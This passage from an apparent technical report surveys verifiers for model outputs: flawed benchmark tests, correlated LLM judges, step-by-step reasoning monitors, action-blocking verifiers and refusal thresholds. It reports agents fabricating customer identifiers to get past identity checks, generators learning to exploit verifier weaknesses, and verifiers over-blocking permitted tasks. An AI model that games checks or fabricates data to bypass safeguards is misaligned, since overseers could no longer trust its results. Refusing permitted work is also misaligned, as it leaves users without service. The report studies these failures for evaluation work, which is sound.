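OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the cases:

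- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular implementation. For example, one issue asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The original developer had put this into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue never mentions the name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked things that the issue didn't ask for. One issue described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the developer's fix had dealt with three bugs, and the tests check all three.
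- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages apply only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems have faults. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Retries help little against a narrow test, because every correct program fails unless it happens to match the hidden detail. A model can also match the detail from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that version 4.1 of the software might have added the parameter, so it had evidently seen the release notes in training. A team that builds its own gate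 can avoid this problem by stating every required name and behaviour in the task.

Brown and colleagues found similar faults in CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. Of 122 problems that came with correct Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one of these solutions. Some problems allow several right outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. In the CodeContests part of the October 2026 replication, Iyengar found the same link between generator strength and false acceptances, using the public tests as the verifier and the full set of tests as the truth. Because the full set can reject correct programs, some of the programs counted as false acceptances may have been correct.

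Tests can also give different results for the same program, as Brown and colleagues found for 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite. In two issues, the program handles Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a program that doesn't sort the items passes on some runs and fails on others. In a gate, running the tests again after a failure is risky, because a program that passes one run in five has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five runs. A safer rule is to run inconsistent tests several times and accept a program only if it passes every time.

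### Finding a correct answer and selecting it

Many questions have no tests to run, so the system has to pick out the correct answer some other way. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 answers per problem, and for 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers then tried to select an answer by majority voting, by a reward model's scores, and by a vote weighted with those scores. When the number of answers increased from 100 to 10,000, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

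Iyengar reports that majority voting on the same samples levels off near 43%, which is 55 percentage points below the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Majority voting cannot close this gap, because on many of these problems the model gives the correct answer less than 1% of the time.

The 98% target is probably too high, because the benchmark checks only the final answer and 10,000 tries leave a lot of room for lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of the MATH problems with one try, reached 57% with 10,000. A verifier that also checked the reasoning would rightly reject some of these correct answers.

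For somewhat better models on easier problems, though, correct answers mostly come from sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the listed answer, and found correct reasoning in 96 of them. The reasoning was mostly correct even on problems the model rarely solved, so a good enough verifier would have correct solutions to recognise. They also found one problem whose listed answer was wrong, and it was the only problem for which the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the listed answer in 10,000 tries.

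### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among several of them is less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent. With independent errors, and each judge right more often than not, a large enough panel would almost never be wrong.

Iyengar used a published set of answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, each with verdicts from eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had accepted wrong answers independently of one another, each at the average rate, we would expect about 15%.

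Three other papers from 2026 found the same pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. No voting rule can correct those 51 items, not even one that requires all nine judges to agree. About half of the mistakes on those items came from overusing the label "contradiction".

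A standard formula turns the average correlation between the judges' errors, *ρ* (rho), into the number of independent judges that would give as much information as a panel of *k*:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With *ρ* = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, so at these correlations, any number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 and 4.8 independent ones, respectively.

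Hossain and colleagues found an even stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different providers, so using better judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. They suggest the dependence arises because developers train and evaluate these models in similar ways.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised judging models with a panel of three general language models. In 73 of the 84 cases where one specialised model was confidently wrong, the panel's median verdict was the same wrong answer. For another specialised model, the panel never beat the most accurate single judge, which the researchers had picked after seeing the results. Agreement from a different type of model is therefore weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than it may seem.

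### When more votes lower precision

Repeated votes can even make a gate worse. The next table shows how often a majority of judges accepts an answer, given the chance that one judge picked at random accepts it.

| Chance of convincing one judge | One vote | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 95% |

Voting makes each answer more likely to get the verdict most judges would give. This helps reject a wrong answer that convinces few judges, but it makes one that convinces three quarters of them nearly certain to pass.

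Whether precision falls depends on what voting does to correct answers as well. Let *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ be the true and false acceptance rates for a majority of *k* votes. Precision on a question depends on the verifier only through the ratio of the false rate to the true one, so *k* votes lower precision exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Voting lowers precision when false acceptances grow by a larger factor than true acceptances, so a rise in false acceptances isn't enough by itself. Iyengar gives two examples in which the generator is right 40% of the time, 60% of the wrong answers convince three quarters of the judges, and the other wrong answers convince 5% of them. With very many votes, the false acceptance rate in both examples rises from 47% to 60%.

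If the judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and never accept the other 10%, voting leaves the true acceptance rate at 90%, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If 60% of the judges instead accept each correct answer, voting raises the true acceptance rate from 60% to 100%, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar then compared one vote with nine votes on real answers to MATH-500 and GPQA's science questions. Each vote came from a randomly chosen judge.

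| Effect of nine votes instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptances | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| False acceptances | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Average precision with unlimited tries | about 72% both times | 56.9% → 63.8% |
| Change in accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, most of the judges accepted many of the wrong answers, so voting accepted more wrong answers than a single judge did. It could add few correct answers, since a single judge already accepted 93% of them. The condition under which voting lowers precision held for the pooled answers and for 61% of the individual problems. The drop in precision was tiny, however, and the eight extra votes were mostly a waste of money. On GPQA, wrong answers were more often accepted by only a minority of the judges, so voting rejected many of them, and precision rose on 86% of the questions.

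Even on GPQA, nine votes were not the best use of a fixed budget if each vote used as much of it as a new candidate. To tell which case applies, a designer can collect several verdicts on each of a few hundred answers whose correctness is known, then compare the two factors. The comparison should be made question by question, because a forecast based on the judges' average error rates overestimated the gain on GPQA, at 10 points instead of the actual 4.8.

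### Finer scores, separate criteria and tools

Researchers have also improved the individual judge. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combine three methods, none of which needs any training.

The first method is to use a finer score. A judge that gives a single score from 1 to 5 often gives a good attempt and a bad one the same score. But a language model assigns a probability to every score it could write, and the average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities, contains more information. For example, on a 20-point scale, a judge that assigns a probability of 60% to 18 and 40% to 15 has an average score of 16.8. The second method is to repeat the evaluation and average the results. The third is to replace one overall question with three narrower ones: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs show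 signs of failure.

The researchers tested the methods on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the judge scored a successful attempt higher than a failed attempt at the same task. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change | Before | After |
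|---|---|---|
| From the coarsest score to 20 levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From one evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | about 77.5% |
| From any single criterion to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

These gains are useful but modest. Averaging many evaluations removes random variation but not bias, and Kwok and colleagues saw diminishing returns because the judge kept making related mistakes on the harder examples. Finer scores break ties, but sometimes in favor of the wrong attempt. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. A judge using a scale from 1 to 5 gave a correct attempt and a failed one the same score in 88 of 100 evaluations and scored the correct one higher in the other 12. With the finer score, the judge never tied them, but it scored the correct attempt higher 77 times and the failed one higher 23 times.

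The full system picks the best of several attempts by comparing them in pairs. The next table shows the accuracy of this system, a single attempt, and a perfect selector, whose accuracy equals pass@N.

| | Single attempt | Selected by the judge | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

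The judge recovered 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Verified, the best of the three models scored 76.8% alone, and selection added about seven solved issues out of 500, far fewer than the number of issues with faulty tests. The judge was a small model checking the work of much larger ones, so a stronger judge might do better.

The system ranks attempts and never refuses, so none of these figures is a true-acceptance or false-acceptance rate. To use it as a gate, someone would still have to add a threshold and measure how many wrong attempts pass it.

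Tools can help when a judge is weak at a specific skill. Kang and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got much worse at checking calculations as they included more numbers, and that letting the model write and run code removed most of the problem. On MATH-500, a 1-billion-parameter judge with a code check before it selected answers better than an 8-billion-parameter judge without one. The code check used about 610 tokens per solution, compared with about 4,400 for the judge's evaluation.

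The code check catches calculation errors but misses solutions that calculate the wrong thing correctly. It can also reject a correct answer, and that rejection is final. The check helped most with algebra, number theory and counting problems of medium difficulty, but results got worse in geometry and on the hardest problems.

If no better verifier is available, a designer can improve the generator instead, since a higher success rate raises precision with any verifier that is better than chance. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately for each hard programming problem, using practice problems the model wrote for itself. They filtered its answers with verifiers ranging from one that accepts everything to the full set of tests. At every verifier strength, their method gave the highest share of correct answers among those accepted, and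 its lead was largest with weak verifiers. With no verifier, the training added 35 percentage points. The method failed on problems that the model could almost never solve before training. Training a model anew for each problem also takes far more compute than drawing a few extra candidates.

### When a generator adapts to the verifier

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 ordinary wrong answers through a verifier and it accepts 10, a rate of 1%. If the developer then trains the generator to produce answers that the verifier accepts, training rewards the mistakes behind those 10 answers as much as it rewards correct answers. The generator may start to make these mistakes more often, and the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts can climb well above 1% without any change to the verifier.

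Stroebl and colleagues warn that training with an imperfect verifier may teach a model to exploit the verifier's weaknesses instead of solving the task. A similar problem can arise without training if a developer tries many prompts or models and keeps the one whose answers pass most often, since that one may not be the one that is most often right.

A developer can't tell from the verifier's verdicts whether the generator has become better at the task or only better at passing the check, because the verdicts look the same in both cases. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the false acceptances on HumanEval and MBPP if they had used the original tests both to filter the programs and to grade them. The developer therefore has to measure the false acceptance rate on the final system's answers with a check that played no part in training or selection, such as a separate set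 of tests or a careful human review.

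## Checking the reasoning before the final answer

The gates described so far check a finished answer. A reasoning model may have made its decisive mistake thousands of words earlier, and everything it wrote after that is wasted. Some finished answers also contain too little to check. If the answer to a maze question is "three right turns", a verifier would have to solve the maze to check it, but it could easily check each move in the model's reasoning.

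Bhat and colleagues' *interwhen* system checks a model's reasoning while the model is still writing. Its developers, who include Kambhampati, the proposer of LLM-Modulo, call the approach "LLM-Process-Modulo". An older method, Tree of Thoughts, also checks partial solutions, but it makes the model propose one step at a time and keeps the most promising branches. On maze questions, Tree of Thoughts used about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary run. *interwhen* lets the model reason in its own way and interrupts only when a check fails.

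### A maze, step by step

The Maze test set has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about mazes written as text, such as how many right turns lead from the start to the exit. A run goes like this:

1. The model starts reasoning as usual. At regular intervals, a monitoring program forks it, which means that a copy of the model continues from the same text.
2. The monitor has the copy list the moves so far in a fixed format, with the position, direction, type of turn and running count for each move. This takes about 300 tokens. Meanwhile, the original keeps writing.
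3. A Python program replays the listed moves on the grid. It looks for collisions with walls, positions that don't fit the move, and turns with the wrong name.
4. If the program finds no error, the monitor discards the copy and leaves the original alone.
5. If it finds one, the monitor stops the original and deletes what it has written since the fork. It then adds feedback in the model's own voice, beginning with "Wait" and naming the faulty step, and the model resumes from there.
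6. If the listed moves reach the exit without an error, the monitor adds that the path is correct, along with the number of turns, and has the model answer at once.
7. If the model finishes reasoning by itself, it has to write out its path in the same format, and the program checks that too.

After five failed corrections, the system outputs "No solution", which is a refusal.

Suppose the path runs down the page and then to the right. For someone walking down the page, this is a left turn, but a model could easily record it as a right turn because the move goes right. The program would catch this at the next fork, before the wrong count reached the answer. (The rule is easy to get wrong. In the first version of their paper, Bhat and colleagues give a change from south to east as an example of a right turn. This is probably only a slip in the text, since a verifier with that rule would have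 rejected many correct paths.)

The researchers measured the feedback's effect by replaying saved runs and making the model answer immediately, once just before a feedback message and once just after it. On Maze, the first message raised the average probability of the correct option from 40% to 88%. Over all messages, the gain was 33 percentage points on Maze but only 8 on SpatialMap, a set of questions about where places lie relative to each other.

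### Step checks and final checks compared

Bhat and colleagues also compared step checking with a loop that applied their verifiers only to the final answer. Both used Qwen3-30B as the generator and had a limit of four attempts. The figures in brackets give the tokens used, as a percentage of an ordinary run. The last column, from an earlier version of the paper, gives pass@4, the accuracy of four fresh samples with a perfect final check.

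| Task | Unaided | Final check only | Step checks as well | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 88.5% | 88.8% (100%) | 97.9% (133%) | 91.2% |
| SpatialMap | 74.7% | 74.8% (100%) | 85.3% (154%) | 81.6% |
| Verina (writing Lean functions) | 56.1% | 64.0% (216%) | 76.5% (226%) | 74.6% |
| ZebraLogic (largest logic puzzles) | 79.2% | 97.4% (145%) | 99.5% (117%) | 97.4% |
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 99.5% (106%) | 99.5% (69%) | 99.5% |

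On ZebraLogic and the Game of 24, where the final checks are exact, the step checks mainly saved tokens. In the Game of 24, the system used fewer tokens than the unaided model because the monitor signals the model to stop as soon as a fork produces a correct expression.

On Maze, the final check seems to have done almost nothing. The unaided model answered 1,328 of the 1,500 questions correctly, and the loop answered 1,332. The check must have accepted nearly all the wrong answers, rather than rejecting them and the retries failing, because every rejection triggers another run and token use did not rise. A single retry for each of the 172 wrong answers would have increased it by about 11%. On SpatialMap, token use rose by only 0.06%, or roughly one extra run in 1,500. Retries do appear in the token counts for the other three tasks. Allowing four attempts instead of two changed nothing on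 Maze because the loop hardly ever used a second one.

The likely reason is that an ordinary run ends with the letter of an option, which contains no moves to replay. In an earlier version of their paper, Bhat and colleagues say the final Maze check covers only the number of turns. If the check had compared that number with the true one, it would have rejected the wrong counts. So for Maze and SpatialMap, the comparison is between step checking and hardly any checking.

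Pass@4 is a fairer comparison because it is the best score a final check could reach with four fresh samples. Step checking beat it by about 7 points on Maze and 4 on SpatialMap, which is possible because feedback leads the model to answers that fresh samples rarely contain. But the advantage depends on the generator. With QwQ-32B, a single run with step checks scored 87.8% on Maze, below the 94.7% for pass@4.

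#### How much of the gain comes from the checks?

Step checking also requires the model to set out its path in a fixed format. In an earlier version of the paper, Bhat and colleagues tested this format without a verifier. The format alone raised accuracy from 88.5% to 95.5% on Maze and from 74.7% to 83.3% on SpatialMap. Adding the verifier raised these figures to 98.7% and 86.1%. By this measure, the format accounts for about 7 of the 10 percentage points gained on Maze and 9 of the 11 on SpatialMap. The verifier removed almost three quarters of the remaining errors on Maze, but only about a sixth on SpatialMap.

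Some feedback also clarifies the question. When the model gets a question about compass directions in a maze wrong, the feedback includes a note that the question is about general direction, not whether the squares are adjacent. For some counting questions in SpatialMap, the note is that "north" excludes "northeast". The unaided model never receives these clarifications, but a designer could put them in the original prompt. Before building a monitor, it makes sense to try a clearer question and a fixed answer format, since neither needs a verifier.

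### What the system guarantees

The developers have described their guarantee in three ways. The February 2026 abstract claimed a 10-point accuracy gain over other methods that use extra computation, with "100% soundness". According to a table in the same version, this means that every answer the system outputs is correct, or 100% precision in this report's terms.

In the abstract on the ICLR workshop page, Bhat and colleagues instead claim 100% soundness "with respect to full verifier", which means only that every emitted answer passes the verifier. The November version narrows the claim further, saying that emitted answers satisfy all the verifiers, apart from errors in extracting the values that the verifiers read. Microsoft's page for the paper still has the February wording.

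Some of the verifiers check much less than correctness. For Verina, the verifier checks only that the Lean code compiles, so the system can output a function that returns the wrong number without violating the later guarantees. The reported accuracy of 76.5% comes from running the programs on test cases, and the remaining 23.5% may include both refusals and wrong programs that compiled.

The SpatialMap verifier uses the solver Z3 to look for contradictions. Suppose the question states that the school and the shop are both north of the park. The claim that the school is north of the shop passes because it contradicts neither statement, even though they don't establish it. ZebraLogic uses the same kind of check, but there a set of assignments that passes is guaranteed to be correct. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so any assignments consistent with all the clues must be part of it.

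The claimed accuracy gain also changed, from 10 points to "reasonable improvement" in the workshop abstract. The 10-point figure fit only Maze. In the February results, step checking beat the best of four samples, chosen by a language-model judge, by 9.5 points on Maze, 3.4 on SpatialMap and 0.2 on the Game of 24.

Microsoft Research's video presentation *Introducing Interwhen* describes the rule as giving no answer if verification fails. A program can enforce that rule exactly because it depends only on the verifier's verdict.

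### When feedback improves the reasoning

Feedback can in principle make reasoning worse, for example by talking a model out of a correct step. Bhat and colleagues study this with a Markov model, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The reasoning is in one of two states, valid or in violation of a rule. Their model has these quantities:

- *δ* is the chance that valid reasoning goes wrong at the next step.
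- *γ* is the chance that invalid reasoning recovers without help.
- *β* is the chance that the verifier detects a violation.
- *φ* is the chance that the generator repairs a detected violation.

If *q*ₜ is the probability that unaided reasoning is valid after *t* steps, then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,q_t + \gamma\,(1-q_t)$$

Now add a verifier that raises no false alarms. Valid reasoning continues as before, but invalid reasoning has a new chance of recovery, *b*. The verifier either detects the violation and the generator repairs it, or the verifier misses it and the generator recovers by itself:

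$$b = \beta\varphi + (1-\beta)\gamma$$

The probability *r*ₜ of being valid with feedback follows the same equation, with *b* in place of *γ*. Feedback then never lowers the probability of being valid, at any number of steps, if three conditions hold:

1. The verifier raises no false alarms.
2. The generator repairs a detected violation at least as often as it would recover unaided (*φ* ≥ *γ*).
3. Valid reasoning stays valid at least as often as invalid reasoning recovers unaided (1 − *δ* ≥ *γ*).

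The second condition makes *b* at least as large as *γ*, so from the same starting point, the next step is at least as likely to be valid with feedback as without it. The third condition means that being ahead at one step can't put the system behind at the next. Repeating the argument for each step covers a run of any length.

Bhat and colleagues use "false alarms" for what this report calls false rejections. Their detection rate *β* is 1 minus the false acceptance rate, calculated for steps instead of answers. The first condition therefore requires a complete verifier, but none of the three conditions requires a sound one. A verifier that misses most violations can still give useful feedback, but a gate that relies on it will let wrong answers through.

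#### The telecom example

The researchers applied the model to two rules from the telecom customer-service tasks. They estimated *δ* = 0.45 and *γ* = 0 from the unaided agent, and *β* = *φ* = 1 with no false alarms from the runs with feedback. All three conditions hold. For an agent that starts out compliant, the equations give these probabilities:

| Step | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
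| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 30% | 75% |
| 3 | 17% | 66% |
| 4 | 9% | 70% |
| Long run | 0% | 69% |

The measured compliance rate rose from 0.62 to 1.00. This matches the predicted direction but not the predicted size. Bhat and colleagues claim only that the direction matches, because real runs are short and the last row describes runs that never end. The sizes may also differ because, in the model, a violation counts as one bad step even if the next step repairs it, while the real monitor can remove the offending action.

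The example is weak evidence that reasoning behaves like a two-state Markov process. It covers only two rules, and a program can check from the logs whether the agent followed them. If a verifier blocks every violation of a rule, the agent will always comply with it, whether or not the Markov model is correct.

### Fast checks on algebra

Forking the generator takes extra computation. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) avoids this by checking only equations, which ordinary code can find in the text. The algebra library SymPy substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on a CPU, while the model keeps writing on the GPU. If the sides differ, the monitor deletes everything after the equation and adds a message with the two values, and the model continues from there. The monitor intervenes at most three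 times per question.

They tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five runs per problem:

| Model | Without checks | With checks | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% |

The check flagged an equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers from ordinary runs, depending on the model. With feedback, 21–51% of those flagged cases ended in a correct answer. These figures overstate the effect of feedback, because a model sometimes gets a problem right on a second run without it. The net reduction in wrong answers was 1.8–14.9%. For Qwen3-30B, most of the gain came from problems it solved in some runs but not others, where ordinary retries should also help.

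The check can't detect when the model has misunderstood the question. A model that correctly integrates the wrong function passes every test. The check can also reject correct equations, because the program tests each one without its context. For example, √(4*x*²) = 2*x* is true if the problem states that *x* is positive, but it fails if the program tests *x* = −2.

These checks would make a poor gate. For Qwen3-30B, the program flagged at least 53% of all answers. Wrong answers made up 37.6% of the total, and the program flagged at most 72% of them, or 27% of all answers. The other flagged answers, at least 26% of the total, were correct, though some probably contained a real slip that the model later fixed. A gate that rejected every flagged answer would therefore reject at least two in five correct answers, a true acceptance rate below 60%, and still accept at least 28% of the wrong ones.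 The same checks are useful as feedback, because a model can often still reach the right answer after a false alarm, while a gate would discard the answer.

### Blocking an agent's actions

A final check may come too late because an agent's mistakes can have consequences before it finishes. A monitor can't always undo a payment the way it can delete a paragraph of reasoning, so Microsoft Research runs *interwhen*'s verifiers in parallel with the agent only for reversible tool calls.

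Exact rules suit this arrangement better than vague ones. Under AgentSafetyBench's rules, agents must not ignore "implicit or potential risks" or trust a tool's results without validation. No program can apply these rules exactly. The cautious verifiers described earlier, which a language model wrote for these rules, made the agent safer but less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely. Bhat and colleagues then added verifiers for each request. The safety score rose to 72.31%, from 48.75% with no verifier, while helpfulness on the safe tasks fell from 98.24% to 89.26% and token use rose by 32%.

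This loss of helpfulness is over-blocking, the agent's version of false rejection. The agent's helpfulness also fell from 72.32% to 59.20% on tasks that it could not complete safely, but that drop is desirable. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the tasks. Losing nine points of helpfulness may be acceptable for an agent that handles medical records, but it would be irritating in one that sorts holiday photos.

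#### The verifier tax

Blocking an action can also leave the agent unable to finish its task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax*, using two fairly small open models and 2,970 runs on airline and retail customer-service tasks. They compared an agent that acts directly with agents whose actions a verifier checks first. They counted a success as safe only if the agent reached the goal without breaking any rules, such as the rule against changing an order before confirming the customer's identity.

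Safe success stayed below 5% in most settings, and the agents with verifiers used 2.0–2.8 times as many tokens. After being blocked at least once, the larger model still completed 21% of the simpler tasks, but recovery was close to zero on complex retail tasks. In many of the unsafe successes, the agent made up a customer's identifier to get past the identity check.

Sah and colleagues write in their abstract that the verifiers can intercept up to 94% of non-compliant actions. Their introduction describes the 94% as a share of episodes, which fits the measure they define, the share of episodes with at least one rejection. A verifier could reject one action in nearly every episode and still miss most violations, so the 94% is not a detection rate.

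The set-up was also a weak test of gating. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the third. A gate would have refused at that point, which would have prevented some unsafe successes without adding any safe ones. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has independently replicated the result and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

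The telecom tests of Bhat and colleagues suggest that the extra token use is avoidable, at least when the rules are exact. Enforcing only the written policy made the agent use 17% more tokens. Once the verifiers also covered the rules missing from the policy and the actions each user had requested, the agent used 3% fewer tokens than without any verifier and succeeded far more often. The feedback in these tests can suggest which tool call to make, so a blocked agent doesn't have to guess what the rules allow.

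## When to answer and when to refuse

A refusal lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, but the two rarely matter equally to users. If a tax program refuses to give a figure, its user can ask an accountant, whereas a user who gets a wrong figure may file it and pay a fine. Whether a gate should let an answer through depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### The break-even rule

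Let a correct answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If an answer has probability *q* of being correct, emitting it is worth on average *q* − *c*(1 − *q*). This beats the zero for a refusal exactly when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (*c* = 1), the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm (*c* = 9), the system should answer only when its probability of being right is above 90%. If a wrong answer does no harm (*c* = 0), it should always answer. For a gate, *q* is the probability that a candidate is correct given that the verifier accepted it.

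The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, about machines that classify patterns. Chow gave the machine a "reject option", under which it declines to classify an input if the probability of the most likely label is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad a wrong label is compared with a rejection. No other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

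Suppose a system generates answers to 100 questions and accurately estimates the chance that each answer is correct. That chance is 95% for 40 answers, 80% for 20, 60% for another 20 and 30% for the last 20. The system gives the answers most likely to be correct first, and the last three columns show its total score.

| Questions answered | Correct | Wrong | Error among answers | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 9 |
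|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | **36** | 32 | **20** |
| 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% | 48 | **36** | 0 |
| 80 | 66 | 14 | 17.5% | **52** | 24 | −60 |
| 100 | 72 | 28 | 28% | 44 | −12 | −180 |

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the number of questions answered. The penalty for a wrong answer, *c*, determines how many questions to answer: 80 for *c* = 1, 60 for *c* = 3 and 40 for *c* = 9. The curve is only useful if confidence is related to correctness. Otherwise it is flat at 28%, and the system discards answers at random.

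In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) measured such curves for six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Their system splits each claim into conditions, and a separate model compares each condition with the evidence. Accuracy differed little between the language models, but withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced the error at moderate answer rates. Oddly, the confidence score comes from the most clear-cut essential condition. A claim needs all its essential conditions to hold, so the least certain one would seem a better guide.

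### How many retries are worth it

A designer can apply the break-even rule to each retry. In the earlier example with half easy and half hard questions, answers accepted on later tries are less and less likely to be correct:

| Try on which the verifier accepts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is correct | 89% | 82% | 72% | 59% | 47% |

Another try is worthwhile as long as this chance is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1, the gate should therefore stop after the fourth. The average score per question is 0.24 with one try, peaks at 0.39 with four and falls back to 0.24 with fifty. Higher costs call for fewer tries:

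| Cost of a wrong answer | Break-even chance | Best number of tries | Score at the best number | Score at 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No limit | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 3 | 0.30 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 80% | 2 | 0.16 | −0.88 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1 | 0.003 | −2.36 |

At a cost of 9, even the first try loses on average, so the best number is zero. (With a sound verifier, only the price of computation limits the retries.)

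A fixed budget is also crude because it treats easy and hard questions alike. Accepted answers to the hard questions are correct only 27% of the time, so the best policy at *c* = 1 would be to refuse those questions immediately and keep trying on the easy ones. A gate that could distinguish them in advance would score 0.46.

Stroebl and colleagues ran this experiment with real programs. They used the same HumanEval set-up as in their study of false acceptances, with models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. A correct program earned 1 point and a refusal earned 0, while the penalty for a wrong program was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the same programs and did not penalize computation.

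The best number of tries was finite and often very low. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, it was at most five for all four models in the comparison. With a high enough penalty it was zero, meaning the model was not worth using even if retries were free. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of tries for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for Code Llama, so many more tries were worthwhile with Code Llama when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference. They also don't claim to know which penalty applies to real software, where a bug may be anything from a nuisance to a security hole.

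### What to do when nothing passes

Suppose the gate in the example stops after four rejections. By then it has answered 60% of the questions, and about 95% of the rest are hard. The next table compares the options for these remaining questions. The success rates of the stronger model and the person are invented, and the score uses *c* = 1.

| After four rejections | Accuracy | Answer rate | Precision | Score |
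|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 49.7% | 60.2% | 82.4% | 0.39 |
| Emit one of the rejected candidates | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| Allow six more tries, then refuse | 54.9% | 75.0% | 73.2% | 0.35 |
| Ask a stronger model, right on 60% of these questions | 73.5% | 100% | 73.5% | 0.47 |
| Ask a person, right on 95% of these questions | 87.4% | 100% | 87.4% | 0.75 |

Returning a rejected candidate is a bad idea here, because fewer than one in a hundred is correct. Labelling these candidates "unverified" would let users keep relying on the verified answers, but the labelled ones would be nearly worthless. Returning labelled candidates makes more sense with a verifier that rejects many correct answers.

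Passing a question on raises the expected score if the new solver's success rate on the leftover questions is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That rate will usually be lower than its average on all questions, because the easy ones have already been answered. In the table, adding the stronger model lowers precision from 82.4% to 73.5% but still improves the score. The score leaves out the price of the larger model and of the person's time, which may determine whether passing the question on is worthwhile.

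A partial answer can also be useful if its label shows exactly what is missing, as the placeholder `sorry` does in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a test in which Aristotle, another theorem-proving system, had to translate two mathematics papers into Lean. After 40 hours on one paper, Aristotle produced 751 lines with two gaps and a report identifying the gaps as the paper's deepest parts. On the other, it produced 24 lines whose only theorem was a `sorry`. The labels were accurate in both cases, but only the first file contained much to build on.

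*Discover and Prove* (2026) applies the idea to proofs in ordinary prose. Its prompt tells the model not to guess, to state whether its solution is complete, and, if it is not, to present only partial results that it can prove. The model itself judges whether the solution is complete, whereas in Lean the kernel checks everything outside the marked gaps.

### Cross-examining an answer

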